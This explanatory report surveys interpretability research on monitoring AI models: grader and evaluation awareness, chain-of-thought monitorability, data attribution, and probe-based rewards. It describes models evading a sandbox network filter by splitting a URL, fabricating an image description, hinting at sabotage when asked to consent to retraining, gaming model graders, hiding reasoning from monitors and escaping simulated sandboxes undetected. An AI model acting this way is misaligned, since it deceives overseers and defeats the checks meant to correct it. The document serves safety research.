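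In a test of Claude Mythos 5, the instructions forbade direct internet access, and the sandbox rejected the model's first attempt to fetch a web page. The model then wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, but its next command assembled the address from fragments, which kept the filter from recognising it. According to Anthropic, NLA explanations of the activations at those fragments described a trick to get past the filter. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning could have missed the violation, although the command itself contained enough evidence to catch it.

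In another test, Mythos 5 was asked about an image, but the prompt contained only a placeholder. It described the missing image in detail, while the NLA explanations repeatedly described the answer as fabricated. The model was not using extended thinking, so there was no written reasoning to compare with the activations. A simple program could have caught the fault by checking whether the prompt contained an image, but the NLA explanations also suggest that the model represented its description as false, which would make this closer to dishonesty than to an ordinary mistake.

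Sometimes the explanations point to a cause that engineers could test. When Mythos 5 abandoned its literature search, the explanations referred to an exhausted token budget, although plenty of tokens remained. An engineer could change the displayed budget and see whether the model searched for longer.

Explanations can also make harmless text look sinister. In a simulated session framed as a ritual, Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent to retraining and said it would not sabotage anything. The explanations for the same words referred to "weighing sabotage", although the model's behaviour showed no such resistance. Anthropic warns that because the conversation was about the model's autonomy, the NLA may have picked up associations from the topic that the model had not adopted.

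### Grader awareness during training

Anthropic's most systematic study of a belief that a model holds but doesn't write down was about grader awareness. A model has grader awareness when it internally represents that its work will be scored, and sometimes also how to please the scorer. The researchers studied coding environments used to train a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the final model in important ways. They divided these environments into two groups, one with a high risk of "grader hacking" and one with a low risk. Grader hacking means exploiting a grader that is itself a model.

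For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's own text, generated an NLA explanation for each, and had the explanations judged for signs of grader awareness. In a second pass, a Claude model received any flagged explanations, the text around them, and summaries of the transcript and the training environment. It decided whether the transcript showed grader awareness that the text did not express, and classified that awareness as nominal (only noting that a grader exists) or exploitative (considering how the grader will interpret the model's actions).

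Both kinds were much more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. However, Claude had a description of each environment during the second pass, so it may have been more likely to find grader awareness where it expected a model to be the grader.

As a cross-check, the researchers built probes from pairs of short prompts. One prompt said only that the assistant was writing code, and the other might add that a language model would grade its style. The difference between their activations gave a direction *w*. The researchers then subtracted the average activation from each sampled activation and compared the result, *a*, with *w*:

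cosine similarity = (*a* · *w*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*w*‖)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their length. For *a* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0), it is 3/5, or 0.6, and doubling *a* leaves it unchanged.

Scores were higher in the high-risk environments and, within those environments, higher on transcripts that the NLA method had classed as aware. The comparison within environments is stronger evidence, because the high-risk and low-risk groups may differ in their tasks and writing style. However, both methods could still have responded to the same wording, such as long remarks about code quality.

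The researchers also tried to measure grader awareness with SAEs, but failed. They suspect that their SAEs had no suitable features or that their method of interpreting features missed them, since grader awareness combines several simpler ideas. The scan of Mythos Preview's training transcripts relied on SAE features, so it could have missed grader awareness even where it was common.

Across successive training snapshots, nominal and exploitative grader awareness both rose in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness rose more. A chain-of-thought monitor that looked for written references to guidelines or instructions not contained in the task also flagged more episodes as training went on, but it flagged far fewer than the NLA method did.

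That difference does not show how many faults the monitor missed, because the two methods measured different things. A model can represent that it will be graded without inventing a guideline, and most of what the NLA method found was nominal awareness, which may be harmless. The monitor also detected the upward trend, so engineers without an NLA could have learned that something was changing, although from fewer examples.

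The researchers then tested whether grader awareness influenced behaviour by steering against it. They chose three habits that they believed the graders encouraged:

- presenting minor decisions as judgement calls
- advertising the model's own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

Suppressing grader awareness made these habits less common and lowered the reward for behaviour, which fell most with the vector that most specifically described exploiting a model judge. The solutions' content and strategy seemed to change little, though the researchers did not measure other effects precisely. They saw no severe increase in misconduct.

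The lower reward helps explain the rise over training. If representing the grader helps a model score well, training will tend to strengthen that representation. Training may also teach habits that appear mainly when the model expects to be graded. Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of its staff using the model, so behaviour that earned reward in training might not carry over fully to real work.

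Grader awareness only partly explains these habits. When researchers rewrote training prompts to resemble real use, the habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also have encouraged the habits.

Anthropic did not change training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness. It did not think the results were worrying for the model's alignment, but it advised monitoring grader awareness because too much of it could affect the model's behaviour after release.

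The study improved Anthropic's knowledge of its training run. It found where the belief was common, showed that it was growing and linked it to reward. Leaving training unchanged can be reasonable if the effect is mostly stylistic. But Anthropic had also raised a more serious possibility, that training with grader awareness could give a model a general tendency to exploit success criteria. Suppressing the awareness does not test this directly. A direct test would be to steer the model towards grader awareness and look for more exploitative behaviour, which Anthropic describes but does not report doing. The published evidence therefore does not show that the study gave Anthropic better control of the run.

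### Evaluation awareness without a ground truth

Evaluation awareness, a model's internal or stated belief that it is being tested, makes other safety evidence harder to interpret. In one simulated pharmacy, a system was about to dispense the blood thinner warfarin at ten times the normal dose. Mythos 5 wrote that this was "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be. Any monitor could read that suspicion in the text, but it is harder to detect when a model behaves well because it suspects a test and does not write that down.

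In 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test but didn't write this down. They explained 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations, so they took 4 per cent as an approximate noise floor. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

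The blackmail evaluation, in which the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, gave the opposite result. Suspicion of a test appeared more often in the model's written text than in the NLA explanations. This is partly because the tokens were sampled at random. If a remark takes up 1 per cent of a response, a random sample of 50 tokens misses it about 60 per cent of the time. But even tokens next to the remark produced explanations that didn't mention a test, so sampling more tokens might not solve the problem.

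Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being evaluated, so these results do not establish what it believed. The researchers instead changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction. The measurement was higher on evaluations than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measurement fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

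Steering is a less independent check than rewriting the prompts. If the activations given to the NLA still contain the added "test" vector, its output may simply describe that vector. Even with these checks, a result of 20 per cent on an evaluation does not mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being tested, and the researchers recommend using the figures only for comparisons.

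For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measurements on transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, in which one model tests another in many scenarios.

| Method | Measurement | Possible source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | The highest score on each of three probes over 300 sampled tokens, compared with scores in real use and then averaged | The probes may track other differences, such as a friendlier tone |
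| NLA | The share of the same 300 tokens whose explanations mention a test | The explanations may contain invented claims |
| Follow-up question | The model's own estimate from 0 to 1 that the transcript was a test, averaged over three answers | The model may work this out only when asked, or may answer dishonestly |

All three separated audit transcripts from real use, but they were also higher when another model considered the scenario more suspicious. An invitation to buy weapons-grade nuclear material, for example, is suspicious even if the surrounding details are realistic.

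The correlations between the three measurements were small. For example, if two measurements had a correlation of 0.3, one would account for only 9 per cent of the variation in the other. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may have several aspects, or that some of the measurements may be noisy or biased. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

Anthropic based some audit scenarios on real coding sessions to make them convincing. The probes detected about as little evaluation awareness in these scenarios as in real use, but the NLA and the follow-up questions indicated that the model was markedly more suspicious of them than of real use. An engineer with only the probes might conclude that the tests were realistic enough, while one with only the NLA would keep working on them.

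To see whether the model's belief that it was being tested affected its behaviour, Anthropic suppressed that belief in 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned tests in them. The clearest result came from suppressing a vector based on prompts about agents that behave differently when observed. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, especially by accepting permission it could not verify and by bypassing approval steps. In many of the transcripts with the largest changes, the model still wrote down a relevant concern but went ahead anyway. This suggests that suspecting a test may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one.

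The other two vectors had smaller and less consistent effects. Some of the irrelevant control vectors affected misbehaviour about as much as the successful vector. The increase in misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence on its own that evaluation awareness was suppressing misbehaviour. Mentions of tests also fell, which strengthens the evidence because the controls had no consistent effect on them.

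Steering is still one of the better reasons to work with internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that simpler methods, such as fine-tuning or better data, are often enough, but argues that developers will find it very difficult to keep making test data realistic enough to avoid suspicion, and that steering can complement those efforts. A chain-of-thought monitor can show that a model suspects a test, but not how it would have behaved without that suspicion.

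### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Developers have relied on written reasoning because it often contains evidence of a model's plans. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called monitoring this reasoning a promising but imperfect opportunity for safety. They warned that the opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

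Written reasoning can become less useful if a model solves a problem without writing the steps, leaves out something a monitor needs, or writes in a style that people struggle to follow. Anthropic reported all three concerns to some degree in its June 2026 tests of Mythos 5, and said the model's reasoning was denser and contained more jargon than that of earlier models.

Researchers measure a model's control over its written reasoning by giving it a rule for that reasoning, such as not using a certain word, and counting how often it complies. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that frontier models were poor at following such rules. Three months later, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the same type of test with better prompts. The compliance rate was 30 per cent for Opus 4.8, 64 per cent for Mythos 5 and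 78 per cent for Mythos Preview. The better prompts greatly increased the scores of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, so some earlier low scores may have come from weak prompting.

AISI concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed that the model was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but found it about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. Anthropic attributed the disagreement mainly to differences in the tasks and monitors. AISI also found that Mythos 5 could often carry out a harmful side task without written reasoning, although its attacks then tended to be less subtle.

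By September, safety researchers had the same concern about OpenAI's newest model, Astra. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they believed the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 warning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that ordinary progress contributes to the problem. Pretrained models with lower perplexity tended to reason better without written steps. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the K2-Horizon flagship's loss of 0.88 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.4. Some architecture changes had a similar effect, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call their measures imperfect,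 but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

This makes pretraining loss somewhat relevant to safety, because a lower loss is a sign that the model may be able to do more without leaving a written record. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for this link and called on all leading developers to publish their own figures. draganover also says that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing ways to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

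Architecture can weaken monitoring without making the written reasoning shorter. A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) increased the number of passes from four to six and eight in two open models. The models' reasoning became harder to monitor on some of eight tasks, but its length stayed about the same on most of them. A developer who tracks only length would miss the change.

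Training errors can also make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to a list of such errors that includes training against a monitor and accidentally letting the grader read the reasoning. Anthropic had accidentally let the grader read the reasoning in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes, which is why it tested the model's monitorability so closely.

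AISI returned to the subject in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

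In a separate AISI experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes refusals, which made up 64 per cent of all the model's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions.

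The sandbox result is a failure of action monitoring rather than chain-of-thought monitoring, and it gives no direct evidence that probes or NLAs would have done better. The mathematics result is more relevant to internals because a model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything must do the intermediate work in its activations, which may be the only place to look for it. It is less certain that current tools can find it there. An NLA that reads one layer at a few sampled tokens could easily miss a calculation spread over many layers and tokens.

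### The case for reading text first

AISI still considers monitoring useful, and its tests suggest that developers can improve text monitors before turning to activations. When a weak monitor checked its actions, Mythos 5 completed a harmful side task in more than 60 per cent of attempts, and the monitor was not much better than chance at telling harmful runs from harmless ones. A more capable monitor did substantially better, though it still missed some cases. Switching to a stronger monitor requires no access to the model's weights.

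The evidence for declining readability also has limits. The tests of control measure how well a model can leave something out when told to, not how often it does so unprompted. AISI found that recent models still struggled to keep leaving something out over tens of thousands of words. When Anthropic gave several Claude models mathematics and physics problems with known solution paths, Mythos 5's reasoning stated the path about as often as the other models' reasoning did.

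Text monitoring usually takes less compute than NLA monitoring, even when the NLA reads only a sample. Explaining 50 tokens can take up to 25,000 tokens of output. That is close to the length of the average attempt by the K2 Team's office-work specialist, but the 50 tokens explained are only about 0.2 per cent of that attempt. Explaining 300 tokens, as in the study of evaluation awareness, could take up to 150,000. A text monitor could read the entire attempt and write only a short verdict, and models process text much faster than they write it.

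A reviewer can also check a text monitor's work more easily than an NLA's. If the monitor flags a split web address, the reviewer can look at the command, but an NLA's claim about a motive can't be checked this way. Asking the model follow-up questions is also simple, but it depends on the model answering honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an NLA may be more reliable here, because its training rewards it for describing the activation as fully as possible, not for supporting the model's account of itself.

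Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of post-training that rewards mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, or how much reading one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a model that answers yes and no equally often, the mutual information is one bit if the reasoning always makes the answer clear, and zero if the model writes the same empty phrases every time. The method does not use a monitor during training, which lowers the risk of teaching the model to evade one.

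The training improved monitorability in all three models tested with deliberately degraded reasoning. In models without that damage, it helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. Improving written reasoning may therefore also make internal tools more useful, although a model's reasoning can predict its answer without including everything that influenced the answer.

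## Tracing unwanted behaviour to training data

After researchers traced Claude Opus 4.6's language switching to badly translated prompts, the obvious fix was to correct or remove those prompts. Data attribution helps engineers find such examples. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. Doing that separately for millions of examples would take too much compute, so researchers need a less demanding way to choose which examples to test. Some methods use gradients or activations. Others only search the text or have a second model read it, and these are the baseline that internal tools have to beat.

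### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *f* is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the loss on an unwanted answer, and ∇*f* is its gradient. ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on training example *z*. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of curvatures that describes how quickly the gradient of the whole training loss changes as the weights move. In words, the example pushes the weights in some direction, the curvature limits how far they go, and the influence is the effect of that movement on the behaviour.

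Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures of 8 and 1, and the unwanted answer has the gradient (2, 1). Example A has the gradient (4, 0) and example B has (0, 3). Their dot products with the unwanted answer's gradient are 8 and 3, so A looks more important. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 1 for A and 3 for B, so B ranks higher. The minus sign in the influence formula means that giving B more weight lowers the loss on the unwanted answer, making that answer more likely.

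The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues approximated it layer by layer with much smaller matrices, a method called EK-FAC, and applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights. But they needed a separate gradient for every training example they considered, which takes about as much computation as training on that example once, so they could search only a fraction of the pretraining text. *Influcoder* (2026) calls computing these gradients the main obstacle to using influence methods on large datasets. *LoRIF* (2026) has since applied gradient attribution to a 70-billion-weight model, where a language model rated its top results more relevant than those of an earlier method.

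Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to estimate which training texts most influenced an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. A word search would probably have missed it. However, nobody retrained the model without the scene, and the researchers warn that influence functions poorly match the effect of retraining.

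Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to test influence functions. They removed every example of a grammatical construction or a fact from the training data of small models, and confirmed that the retrained models no longer handled it properly. They then checked whether influence functions would have picked out the removed examples. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but did not always contain the construction or fact itself.

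Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which BM25, a standard way of ranking documents by shared keywords, was better than gradient methods at finding the text that stated a fact. *Influcoder* cites a benchmark in which influence methods instead beat the alternatives at tracing facts and filtering toxic text. Keyword search is still the sensible first step for tracing a fact because it needs much less compute. The extra compute for gradient methods is easier to justify when the wording of the behaviour provides no useful keywords.

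### Projecting examples onto a trait

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in activation space that represent character traits such as sycophancy. Like the simplest probe, each is a difference of means, here between responses that show the trait and responses that do not. Engineers can then score each training example *x* before training on it:

score(*x*) = *v̂* · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

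where *h*(*x*) is the example's average activation, *μ* is the average over the whole dataset, and *v̂* is the trait direction scaled to length one. Take *v̂* = (0.6, 0.8) and *μ* = (1, 1). An example at (4, 5) scores 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5. An example at (5, −2) is just as far from the average, but it scores 0.6×4 − 0.8×3 = 0. Only the first would get a flag.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compared simple probe scores like this with influence functions. The probes performed about as well and were more than ten times faster. In one test on insecure code, a model trained on the full dataset had an "evil" score of about 1 per cent, while a model trained on the subset that *Concept Influence* selected scored about 10 per cent.

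Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, adapted the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO). This form of post-training trains the model on a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt, making the preferred one relatively more likely. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied a side effect in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Before DPO, the model refused harmful requests, such as writing false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

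The researchers took 150 prompts on which the model had changed from refusal to compliance and averaged the difference in activations between the two responses. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the rejected response's activations from the preferred one's. They then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the average in direction. In the top pairs, the preferred response complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused.

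Goodfire reports that removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63 per cent. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs reduced them by 78 per cent. Twenty language models had generated the data, and dropping the data from the four worst models reduced harmful responses by 84 per cent.

Goodfire ran the same test with a gradient method and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the preferred response was. Both beat the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs, but the probe did best when they removed 30,000. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

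The $30 does not cover building the probe. To find suitable prompts, Goodfire generated 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 responses to each, with and without the formatting instruction, from both versions of the model. A language model then had to score all 3.2 million responses for toxicity. The judge needed no such preparation, so the probe saves money only if a team can build it with far fewer samples or reuse it on much more data.

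The judge had a clearer advantage in an independent comparison. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example also misbehaves on unrelated topics. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

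| How Rosser and Lee chose what to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the data | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The gradient method used the most compute of the three internal tools and did barely better than chance. The probe removed most of the misbehaviour, and the judge removed all of it. Risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading, which helped the judge. A probe would be more useful on a dataset too large for a model to read in full, where it could select examples for the judge to read.

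### Predicting what preference data will teach

Researchers can use these methods only when they have a behaviour to look for. *Where do LLM values come from* notes that relatively few studies try to predict behaviour from data, and that one existing method works only if researchers already know which kind of behaviour to test for. Goodfire designed predictive data debugging to find unwanted behaviours that a model would learn from preference data, before preference training begins and without researchers having to list the behaviours first.

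Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain Goodfire's method. It takes three inputs: the preference pairs, the model as it stands before DPO, and an SAE trained on that model's activations. Their main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and Dolci, Ai2's open dataset of about 260,000 pairs. For each pair, a program records which SAE features are more active on the preferred response than on the rejected one. It groups related features and similar pairs into clusters, and calculates for each combination

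Δ = average preferred-minus-rejected score inside the cluster − the same average outside it

Suppose features for going along with a dubious request score +0.4 in a cluster of crime-fiction prompts and +0.1 elsewhere. Δ is then 0.3, which predicts that training will make the model more compliant with such prompts. Subtracting the outside average matters because preferred responses may be longer and activate more features everywhere.

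To check the predictions, the researchers trained the model with DPO, sampled its responses to Dolci prompts before and after, and measured how much each group of features had changed. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in these changes across the whole dataset (an *R*² of 0.9), and 58 per cent for particular kinds of prompt. These are again the vendor's own results. The researchers used the same SAE to make the predictions and measure the outcome, on prompts from the training data, so a high score does not guarantee equally good predictions about behaviour elsewhere.

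Standard tests of the model's outputs confirmed that DPO had made it more willing to answer harmful requests, as the data had suggested. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) also describes several surprises. One cluster of training data rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The trained model invented links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics. It also flattered users who proposed nonsensical physics theories, although general tests of sycophancy had shown almost no change.

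The physics case is good evidence that the method can reveal a problem that ordinary evaluations miss, but weaker evidence that the method needs activations. A language model could read all 260,000 Dolci pairs for roughly $350, at the price of Goodfire's own judge (about 0.13 cents per pair). Goodfire argues that a language model reading the pairs has to guess what the model being trained will learn, whereas activations measure it directly. That is plausible, but the main text of *Anatomy of Post-Training* does not compare the method with a model that reads the pairs.

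The researchers also planted habits in the model. They altered the data for 5 per cent of prompts to make it mention goblins, and it then did so in about half of its responses. Several interventions brought the rate back down. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as a test of removing a trait they already knew about, using a direction built for it. According to Goodfire's shorter account, the pipeline had also identified the goblin habit.

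Natural behaviours were harder to remove. Goodfire tied four of them to particular kinds of prompt, but only the invented links declined by a statistically reliable amount, and they remained more common than before DPO. The researchers tried to stop the strange fan fiction by deleting pairs that matched a simple text-pattern search, but training still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage.

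Ai2 (2026) says Goodfire could find that earlier source because Ai2 had released individual preference pairs, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes. Its account repeats Goodfire's findings and does not mention an independent replication or a corrected version of Dolci.

### Behaviours that filtering cannot remove

Sometimes no small set of examples may be responsible for a behaviour. Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 ordinary examples and chose seven habits that seemed to appear as a result, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10 or 25 per cent of examples that an attribution method ranked highest, and retrained. Methods based on gradients, activations, probes and a language model that read the data generally did no better than random deletion, with refusing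 harmful requests the one clear exception.

Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid". Removing 10 per cent of the examples, fifty times that share, did not make the model use such wording less often. Removing every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of responses with bold text either. Training on coding problems alone produced every one of the seven habits except refusal to some degree.

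Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned an assistant persona earlier in training, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations would bring it out. Their experiment used 1 per cent of the full dataset and a light form of fine-tuning, so a full run might behave differently. But their results are consistent with Goodfire's, whose largest successes also involved refusal. An attribution method will produce a ranked list whether or not the top examples caused the behaviour. Engineers therefore need to retrain without those examples, and compare the result with retraining after random removal, before concluding that they have found the cause.

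### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Engineers can also start from how fine-tuning changed the model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words and used them to steer the fine-tuned model.

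For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk to earn higher returns. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an investigating agent with this information was more than twice as good at naming the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at naming specific details.

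The method shows what the training data was about but does not identify individual examples. A developer who has the dataset could learn the same thing by reading a few dozen examples. Activation differences are more useful to an outside auditor who has both versions of the model but not the data.

An SAE can split the overall difference into separate features. Engineers look for features that became more active after fine-tuning, steer with each one to see whether it affects the behaviour, and then check which training texts activate it most. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used SAE features to study emergent misalignment, and Minder and colleagues cite the OpenAI finding that features representing personas can control it. In such experiments, the researchers already know which data caused the misbehaviour because they chose it. The features help explain why bad behaviour in one area spreads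 to others, which a text search or retraining without the data could not explain.

Minder and colleagues warn that tests on narrowly trained models, including their own, may exaggerate how well internal tools would work after ordinary post-training, which covers many topics. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so the model can lower its training loss by developing a constant bias towards that topic, which persists even on unrelated text. When the researchers removed this bias from the activations, the model did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on other text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly eliminated the bias.

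Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this objection on 61 small models in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They used seven ways of teaching the models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This control matters because a stronger quirk would be easier to detect however the model had learned it.

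The objection largely held up, although the reason was not simply a lack of variety in the data. With equal amounts of quirk-related and unrelated data, the accuracy of activation oracles clearly fell in two of eight comparisons, clearly rose in two, and changed little in four. More realistic training had a clearer effect. When the researchers worked the quirk into the model's normal preference training, investigators using the oracles identified it in about 11 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent across all the trained models. The oracles' success rate was 16 per cent on new models that learned a quirk by imitating the responses of a model that already had it.

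The models had only about a billion weights and the quirks were benign, so the exact figures may not carry over to deception in a large model. Still, the results are a reason to give less weight to success on deliberately altered models, including the financial-advice test in which the judge did best. This objection applies less to Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 and Dolci, where nobody planted the main faults.

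Szablewski and colleagues also found that the tools generally worked best when comparing a model with an earlier version. Outside auditors often don't have an earlier version, but a developer that saves checkpoints during training always does.

### String search on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had that advantage when it investigated why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took overly aggressive actions. It could compare the pretrained model with the final one, and it had SAE features, persona vectors and steering. The comparison, described earlier, showed more cheating and overeagerness after post-training, but modestly less deception and destructive action. The baseline is uncertain because both models were continuing transcripts that may already have contained subtle signs of misbehaviour, and because it is hard to say how a pretrained model would naturally behave as an agent.

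The internal tools did not clearly explain these changes, but a much simpler method sometimes did. Anthropic took key phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour and searched the training data for exact matches. For example, if a model kept bypassing a check before saving code, engineers could search for the command option that turns the check off. Some searches found training data that had specifically reinforced very similar behaviour. Anthropic concluded that direct reinforcement may explain at least some of the changes better than a general internal mechanism.

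Anthropic doesn't report how many behaviours it traced this way, or whether it retrained without the matching data to confirm the cause. But a string search takes little effort, and engineers can inspect the specific task or example behind each match. Tools that examine model internals are more useful when the cause and the behaviour share no wording, as with the Hal scene, or when nobody has noticed the behaviour yet, as with the fish stories in Dolci.

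## Putting internal signals into the training objective

Goodfire used an internal signal to change what the model learned by removing the preference pairs that its probe ranked as most harmful. Developers can go further and build the signal into training itself, so that an attempt earns more or less reward depending on the model's activations. This is the most disputed use of internals, because training may then change the activations without improving the behaviour.

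### Three uses of an internal signal

Suppose a probe for cheating gives a high score to an attempt at a coding task. An engineer can read the transcript, find a loophole in the task and fix it. The training program can filter out the attempt so that it doesn't affect the weights, or it can optimise against the probe by making the probe's score part of the reward or the loss.

The simplest version of optimising against a probe replaces the task reward *R* with

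*R*′ = *R* − *λp*

where *p* is the probe's score and *λ* sets how much it counts. Let *c* be 1 if the attempt really cheats and 0 if it doesn't, and let *e* = *p* − *c* be the probe's error. Then

*R*′ = *R* − *λc* − *λe*

Training favours whatever raises *R*′. The model can raise it by cheating less, which lowers *c*. It can also raise it by producing activations that the probe scores too low, which lowers *e*, and the formula rewards both changes at the same rate. With *λ* = 1 and some invented scores:

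| Attempt | Task reward | Probe score | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Honest, succeeds | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cheats, probe detects it | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheats, probe misses it | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If honest attempts succeed 40 per cent of the time, they earn 0.3 on average, which is better than cheating that the probe detects but much worse than cheating that it misses. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model tries, so the outcome depends partly on whether undetected cheating appears before honest work becomes reliable.

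The effect of the probe's score also depends on whether it is part of the reward or the loss. If it is part of the reward, the training program uses only how well each attempt scored. If it is part of the loss, the program calculates how each weight affects the score and adjusts the weights to lower it. This changes the score far more precisely, whether or not the behaviour improves.

Filtering applies less pressure because discarded attempts carry no penalty. But any cheating the probe misses still receives full reward. If 20 of 100 attempts cheat and the probe catches 18, the other two stay in the update and training reinforces them.

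### Features as rewards

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire trained Google's Gemma 3 12B using probe scores as a reward to reduce hallucinations. Hallucinations are false claims that a model presents as fact.

Hallucinations are expensive to penalise directly, because a judge has to look up every claim in a long answer. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did this with web search on a sample of Gemma's answers, and probes were then trained on Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's verdicts. One probe locates each checkable claim and another estimates the probability that it is false. When that probability is high, Gemma is prompted separately to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. Two more probes grade the response, one for withdrawals and one for corrections.

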